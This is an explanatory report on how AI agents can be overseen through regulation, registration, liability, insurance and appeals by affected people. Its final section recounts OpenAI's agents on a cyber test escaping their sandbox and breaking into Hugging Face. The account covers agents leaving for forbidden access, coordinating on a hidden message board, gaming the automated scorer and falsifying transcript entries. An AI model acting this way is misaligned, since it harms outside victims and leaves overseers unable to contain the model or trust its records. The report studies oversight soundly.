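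The powers mostly apply to developers rather than the organisations that use their models. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Even then, some organisations may not know whether the duties cover them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

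### Making the company ask first

A regulator can also impose a cost by withholding permission. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

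Nolla cannot prescribe without Utah's consent. If the company withholds information, the state can keep it out of the market without proving a violation or collecting a fine. Delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to provide the information. METR, by contrast, can examine Anthropic's models only with Anthropic's consent.

The early stages provide limited evidence. If physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be as high as 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams but not for heart drugs, so a pilot with riskier medicines would need longer stages. A state that is eager to attract AI companies might also loosen the review on schedule whatever the physicians find.

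### A register of models and agents

Case-by-case permission would be slow for a technology that people use in thousands of ways. Hadfield instead proposes that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. They would tell the government in confidence how large each model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but they would not have to pass a test.

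Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to a model would have to check that the model's registration was valid, and would face a penalty if it didn't, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield therefore calls registration an "off-switch", and suggests software might check a model's registration every time somebody uses it.

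Agents would also need a register so that people who suffer a loss know whom to sue. American companies already register an address and a representative who receives legal papers, so a plaintiff needn't track down the shareholders. An agent's registration would likewise identify a person or business responsible for it. A hospital clerk who received an agent's request for a patient's records could look up which insurer was behind it. Hadfield adds that if lawmakers one day allow agents to own property and make contracts in their own names, the agents will need assets or insurance to pay claims against them.

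Registration works best on agents whose income comes from law-abiding customers. It would do little about an agent that breaks into a computer, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because the victim never agreed to deal with the agent and had no chance to check its registration. Suspending a popular model would also disrupt every business that relied on it, so governments might hesitate, as they would over a recall. The United States has no such register for AI, though China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

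### Who pays when an agent does harm

Courts can impose costs without waiting for a regulator to act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It was a small claim about a simple system and doesn't bind other courts, but the principle that an organisation is responsible for what its system does to customers is easy to extend to agents.

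What the vendor and the developer owe is harder to decide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial loss. A worker whose health suffered because an agent wrongly delayed her treatment might have a claim, though she would have to show that the delay caused the harm. She could not use the directive to recover the refused payment itself.

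Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, as Shavell warned, but some American insurers are now withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Without cover, a large company has more reason to be careful because it will pay for the harm itself, but a small company may be unable to pay its victims anything.

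Other insurers offer cover with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits and tests against its own standard. Unlike an auditor who only collects a fee, an insurer loses money when it misses a fault, so it has good reason to look carefully. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist for agents. Many customers may also run agents on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, which is much harder for an insurer to handle than many independent accidents.

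### What the United States lacks

No US federal agency has powers over AI models comparable to the European Commission's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect a particular violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

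Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with power to set enforceable standards (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Penalties would reach $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to stop quickly, but a single violation would have to continue for 400 days to reach $100 million in penalties. A company could therefore profit from a valuable shortcut that lasted a few weeks, unless the board counted many violations.

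Five days later, when six companies signed the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill that would have made reviews mandatory. In the House, a draft bill would override state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating how people use AI. If it passed before Congress created a federal regulator, it could remove rules such as California's without replacing them with anything comparable. The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November may make binding rules more likely, but President Trump can still veto any bill that contains them.

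### Staff, speed, innovation and capture

Critics doubt that regulators have enough staff to use such powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official gave different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), with 38 people in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team, out of 145. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but these depend on the 2027 budget.

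Funding posts at the EU AI Office may not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute pays senior technical staff $126,000 to $175,000, well above the AI Office's range, and has priority access to national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues could not find a clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power it needs. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay.

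Supporters reply that only a few companies build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on them and not wait for a major incident. With teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, 38 people could run about fifteen studies at once if they did nothing else. They have other work, but even three or four studies a year would give each leading developer a real chance of being examined. The same argument doesn't apply to the thousands of organisations that use agents, whose oversight would have to rely more on registration and insurance.

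Speed is a harder problem. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Emergency measures are quicker, though, and an information request can have an effect within weeks. But foreign governments can make the Commission hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

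Costly rules may also keep useful products off the market. Developers could launch later in Europe or not at all, and start-ups will find lawyers and tests harder to afford than Google does. Mills reports that European companies' worries about falling behind American and Chinese rivals contributed to the delay of the high-risk duties. The loss is hard to estimate because nobody can count products that were never launched. Supporters can limit it by reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models and the riskiest uses, as the AI Act tries to do, and requiring only basic disclosure from others. Some loss will remain, because any authority that can stop dangerous products will sometimes stop useful ones.

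Finally, a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem economists call capture. The AI Act is vulnerable to capture because companies supply much of the expertise behind its rules. Industry provides most members of the body that writes the Act's technical standards. Late in the drafting of the Code of Practice, critics complained that several American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the text.

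Ayres and Braithwaite expected this problem, since a regulator that regularly persuades companies will get to know them well. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the right to sue when the regulator fails to act. The EU has adopted only a small part of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes confidential channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers, and businesses that build on other companies' models. If the Commission opens a case after such a business complains, it must hear the business before closing the case. The procedural rules give individuals no equivalent right, so a person harmed by an agent can report it but can't make the AI Office pursue the complaint.

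## The case for appeals by the people affected

Advocates of appeals would give people affected by an AI agent's decision a way to appeal it themselves to someone with the power to reverse it. They argue that these people are the agent's best monitors, because they are often the first to notice a mistake and have the strongest reason to pursue it.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

The classic version of this argument concerns the US Congress, which scholars had accused of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) replied that these critics had looked for "police patrols", in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. It argued that Congress relied more on "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy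 from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

Fire alarms take less effort from Congress because the people who complain do much of the work of finding violations. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct nobody objects to, and it misses violations that hurt people because it sees only a sample. McCubbins and Schwartz added that laws are often vague, and that complaints give legislators a chance to work out what they meant.

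The argument also applies well to an insurer's claims agent. The injured worker knows that she sent her scan and that she still can't lift a box, which an auditor might never learn from the file. As the agent decides more claims, more people can complain, while an audit team stays the same size. Appeals also concern the agent's real work rather than a test of it. If a statute guarantees the right to appeal, the insurer can't withdraw it.

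However, McCubbins and Schwartz were mainly explaining what suits legislators, who gain most by helping voters who complain. A person who doesn't know that an agent harmed her, or is too ill to write a letter, won't raise an alarm. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) criticised both scholars who assumed that oversight fails and those who assumed that it works.

How much an overseer can learn from an appeal depends partly on how hard it is to file. If an appeal takes a day's work and a doctor's letter, mostly people with strong cases will file one, and many who were wronged will give up. If it takes one click, more people who were wronged will appeal, but so will more people with weak cases. AI tools that write appeals are likely to increase both kinds of appeal.

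### What European law lets a person contest

The best-known right of this kind is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

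An insurer could try to get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "approve" on every refusal, but EU data protection authorities say that such a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Another way around the word was to split the work between two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank couldn't have explained the score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a software vendor whose agent recommends refusals that an insurer almost always follows.

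To contest a decision, a person also needs to know how it was made. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. This approach is workable for a credit score, but a language model's explanation of its own refusal is less reliable, so a person contesting an agent's decision would also need evidence of what the agent did.

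Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects her, and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the developer has no direct duty to her, although it must give the deployer the information needed to answer.

It is less clear when this right begins. The delay to the high-risk duties covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so until those rules start in December 2027, a company can argue that no system counts as high-risk. Even after that, the right might not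 help the injured worker, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health and life insurance but not a private insurer's decision on a claim.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users another route by letting them take a platform's decision, often one made by software, to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in more than 1,800 disputes they examined in the first half of 2025, as Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

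The centre made more than 7,000 further decisions without seeing the content. If a platform doesn't supply the material within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. With these cases included, users won 88% of the time, but the higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the evidence. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, and the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150 of their cases.

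Counting missing evidence against the company is a good rule in principle. The EU's new product liability rules contain a similar presumption, and a court can then order the company to pay. The dispute bodies' rulings aren't binding, however, so a platform loses very little by withholding the content. Platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith, but Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its rulings.

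### How many refusals are wrong?

A high reversal rate on appeal does not show that a system is wrong most of the time, because it covers only the decisions people appealed. Suppose an insurer's agent refuses 100,000 claims in a year, 1,000 people appeal, and the appeal body overturns 800 of the refusals. If the appeal body is always right, 800 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 200 were right. Nobody has examined the other 99,000, so the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those were all right, to 99.8%, if they were all wrong.

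The 80% reversal rate would be a good estimate for all refusals only if the people who appealed were typical. They may have had unusually strong cases, in which case 80% is too high. But the worst mistakes may have affected people too sick or too poor to appeal.

An overseer can estimate how many refusals were wrong by drawing 400 at random and having independent experts re-examine them. If the experts find that 120 were wrong, or 30%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), about 4.5 percentage points. That means roughly 25,500 to 34,500 of the year's 100,000 refusals were wrong. The margin is largest when half the refusals are wrong, at 4.9 points. It would be nearly the same for a million refusals, because it depends almost entirely on the sample size.

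So overseers can use a small "police patrol" audit to answer a question that a thousand "fire alarm" appeals left open, with fewer than half as many reviews. Utah's weekly check of Nolla's prescriptions is an audit of this kind. The experts must judge correctly from the file, and they may not be able to if the agent never recorded that a scan was missing.

Appeals are better than random samples at finding rare faults. Suppose the agent mishandles every claim from one small hospital, 100 refusals in all. A random sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one of them. If each of the 100 patients has a 1% chance of appealing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Somebody then has to notice that the fault behind the appeal affects other patients too.

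Appeals alone may also do little to deter the insurer, because most only make it pay what it already owed. If 30,000 refusals were wrong and it had to reverse only 800, a wrong refusal had a 2.7% chance of being corrected. At that rate, wrongly refusing $5,000 claims would be profitable on average unless the insurer had to pay at least $187,500 after each successful appeal.

### American patients who appeal

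No published case yet shows how appeals against AI agents work at scale. The closest evidence comes from simpler automated decisions, or from decisions that involved both people and software.

American health insurers often require patients to get approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research group KFF, covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake, these figures put the share of all denials that were wrong between 9% and 98%.

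Newer figures are available because a rule required insurers to publish their 2025 results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure isn't evidence of an improvement since 2024, because it covers only six insurers and only non-urgent requests.

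A reversal may mean that the insurer was wrong, or that the doctor's first request lacked a document. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. A government watchdog has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully. If so, a high reversal rate partly shows that appeals work. The new rule doesn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have received none.

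Winning an appeal doesn't always stop the same insurer from refusing again. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing home association, who said he had helped residents of his own homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and that they won every time. He has a financial interest in longer stays, but if his account is right, a resident could keep winning and still have to appeal again a few weeks later.

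Some patients have gone to court over an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that the insurer used nH Predict to cut off care, that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

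Many people online treat the 90% as an "error rate", but even if both numbers are correct, we can learn almost nothing from them about the other 99.8% of patients. UnitedHealth denies the central claim. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The surviving claims are about contracts. The insurer stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the patients argue that the insurer broke this promise. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's internal AI board oversaw it (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the source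 code, data or rules. None of the individual appeals gave patients access to documents like the ones the court ordered UnitedHealth to provide.

The families sued in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the schedule may slip further.

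### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a system can continue after people start winning appeals against it. From 2015, the government's welfare department used software to compare benefit payments with annual income from tax records. If a person didn't supply payslips, the software spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The department would demand that she repay benefits she had honestly claimed while she had no income.

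Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began ruling in early 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department complied in the individual cases, but it kept averaging and didn't appeal. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher division that published its decisions. First-level rulings bound nobody else, and they were unpublished, so the next person to receive a demand had no easy way to learn about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, criticised this failure and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

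Lawsuits had more effect, although the government tried to settle the first important one in the same way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued with her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had been unlawful. That month it stopped relying on averaging alone, more than two and a half years after the early tribunal rulings. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

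A single court ruling ended SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't have to tell people that it had flagged them, so hardly anyone could have appealed. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers therefore challenged the law behind the system.

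The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that this law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, and the court held that without this information nobody could check whether it discriminated. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal.

The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had also faced a tool whose method was secret, but it let judges keep using the tool with warnings. The two cases involved different laws and uses, but much of the difference in outcome came from who bore the burden of the missing evidence. The Dutch result may also have been easier to obtain because press reports suggested that SyRI had found little fraud, so the government wasn't giving up much.

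### When one appeal changes other cases

Publishing the 2017 rulings would probably have shortened Robodebt. Welfare lawyers could have cited them in every similar case, and journalists could have asked why the department kept losing. The Royal Commission recommended publishing anonymised first-level decisions on social security when they settle an important legal question. For AI agents, a useful register of rulings would also record which agent and version made the decision under appeal.

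A binding precedent goes further because it obliges lower courts and tribunals to decide similar cases the same way. But a company that expects to lose can pay the person with the strongest case before a ruling, as the Australian government in effect did with Masterton. An insurer can afford to do this hundreds of times. An appeal body could prevent companies from avoiding a precedent this way if the law let it rule on the general question after the individual has been paid.

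People can also pool their complaints. Three civil society groups sent more than 1,000 disputes about hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of those it reviewed. The groups chose which posts to challenge, so that rate is weak evidence of how platforms treat hate speech in general. But the disputes show that platforms repeatedly miss similar posts, for example in Slovak, for which moderation software seems to be weak. The centre knew of only a handful of rulings that platforms had carried out. However, it sent examples to the European Commission and national regulators, which have legal powers it lacks, for a report on systemic risks.

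Courts can also look for patterns in the appeals they hear. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which draws on a study of American disability benefits, proposes that federal courts analyse data from those appeals and press agencies to fix recurring problems wherever they occur. A judge who sees the same mistake in forty files can ask what caused it, which would be difficult if forty judges saw one file each.

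The most powerful addition would be a duty to correct similar cases. If a tribunal finds that one of the agent's standing instructions is unfair, the insurer would have to find and reopen every refusal that followed from it. In the earlier example, repaying 800 successful appellants costs $4 million, while repaying all 30,000 people costs $150 million. The duty would give the insurer a much stronger reason to find the fault itself, but also a reason to fight the first appeal as hard as it can, so the worker would need a lawyer or an organisation to support her.

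This duty is easier to carry out with software than with human clerks, because a company can search for every case decided under a particular rule. Decisions by an agent that interprets each file from scratch are harder to search, because two refusals may rest on the same misreading of a doctor's abbreviation without any written rule connecting them. The insurer would have to rerun old claims through a corrected agent and send any that come out differently to human reviewers.

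### When an agent acts without announcing a decision

All these procedures begin with something to contest, such as a refusal letter, a debt notice or a suspended account. But an agent can harm people without producing anything they can contest. It might wait for a hospital record that never comes and leave a worker's claim open for months. A letting agency's agent might answer the first twenty enquiries about a flat and ignore the rest, or a company's purchasing agent might stop asking one supplier for quotes. The people affected may blame bad luck, and many will not know that an agent was involved.

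It is unclear how far European law covers this. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a "decision" can include a score that one company passes to another, and an agent's choice to ignore a tenant's enquiry might qualify if the consequences for her were serious enough. Article 22 would be harder to apply to a dozen small delays, none of them significant alone. The supplier, if it is a company, has no rights under the GDPR. People can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them, but they first have to suspect that it does.

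Lawmakers can remedy delays fairly simply by treating silence after a deadline as a refusal. The EU already does this when someone asks one of its institutions for a document. If the institution doesn't answer in time, the person can go to court as though it had refused. A similar rule would let the worker appeal after, say, 30 days without an answer, and the insurer would have to explain its agent's delay.

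A deadline doesn't help the tenant, because nobody owed her an answer. A duty to tell people they are dealing with an agent, and whom to contact about it, would help her a little. But she still couldn't see how the agent treated the other applicants, so she couldn't tell whether it had passed her over because of her surname or because she wrote an hour too late. A regulator could find out by sending matched enquiries under different names, which researchers have long done to detect discrimination by human landlords.

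## What each overseer did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had never agreed to deal with the agents, had no refusal letter to contest, and at first didn't know whose agents they were. State officials, members of Congress, the European Commission, invited researchers and Hugging Face itself all responded, so the break-in allows an unusually direct comparison of what each can do about the same event.

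### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of what outsiders know about the sequence of events comes from OpenAI's 26 August technical report.

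The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on online files it couldn't reach tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

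On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and to the agents' improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. Staff then discovered the break-in, took the server offline and added restrictions. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

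The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take control of parts of its live systems. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

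Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its models were responsible.

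Before the attack, nearly all the evidence of trouble was inside OpenAI, where no external overseer was looking. If OpenAI had been required to tell someone outside the company about the server break-in when its staff discovered it on 5 July, that person might have asked whether it was safe to resume testing two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

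### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 automated actions and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. It didn't need anyone's permission to read its own logs or publish what it found.

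This supports the argument that the people an agent harms are often its best monitors. But Hugging Face is a technology company that can recognise an automated attack, and other victims were less able to do so. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a Reuters investigation that tied OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Journalists had to make the connection, which became public only in September or later.

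Hugging Face's announcement probably also made it harder for OpenAI to stay quiet. Once the two companies had matched the stolen credentials, Hugging Face knew who was responsible and could have said so publicly. OpenAI might well have disclosed the incident anyway, as it had disclosed a separate sandbox escape the day before. But a company that finds such an incident before the victim does has much more choice about whether to disclose it.

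In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED listed Meta among several companies that had disclosed no similar incidents, and warned that their silence didn't show that none had happened. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face news, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One of Anthropic's recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

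Grossman's unravelling went only part of the way here, because outsiders still couldn't tell whether the other companies had incidents to hide.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

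The original plan was a two-day visit. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts.

They also checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which makes it much less likely that the transcripts were handed over selectively. Outsiders who depend on a company's data can rarely make a check like this.

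The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

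Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

The outsiders' findings differ from OpenAI's account of why the agents broke in. OpenAI described the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, storing the answers more securely would do little to prevent a repeat.

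The second difference is about the agents' records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. An overseer who relies on an agent's logs needs to know which version is right.

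### What the investigators agreed not to ask

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, any concealment, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore report unfavourable findings about the agents but had no mandate to judge the people who ran them. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational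 failures".

News reports differ about the period the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. According to the investigators' report, OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which explains the discrepancy. Neither period includes the warnings in May or the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

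The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but said they could not rule it out.

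OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

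Voluntary review produced more than a sceptic might have expected. OpenAI gave outsiders detailed evidence of its agents' misconduct within weeks, and disclosed the awkward decision of 27 June in its own report. It did both before California's attorney general announced a formal investigation. But the decision is public only because OpenAI chose to describe it, and no independent investigator has published an account of who knew what.

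### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began making changes long before any authority could have ordered them. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and began closing the agents' routes out of the sandbox. It later removed the package server from that environment. On 25 July, it stopped training and using the research model at the centre of the attack and the models derived from it, and moved the copies into restricted storage.

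OpenAI's longer-term plan has four parts. The company wants several independent layers of security around its research systems, so that one failure doesn't let an agent escape. It is also expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning, changing how it trains and tests models, and centralising incident response. OpenAI has since told reporters that it notified affected organisations and created a framework for identifying and disclosing similar behaviour.

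Some of these changes were hard to make, since a developer doesn't lightly give up a capable research model. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act. The agents had attacked its infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, and customers would be reluctant to buy agents from a company that couldn't control them. The changes are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an unwelcome demand.

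Outsiders also cannot judge how well the remedies work. OpenAI reported that its standard product safeguards could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in ExploitGym. But it called some of these experiments preliminary, and the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to assess the remedies. The incident also happened in research, where OpenAI deliberately runs some models without product safeguards.

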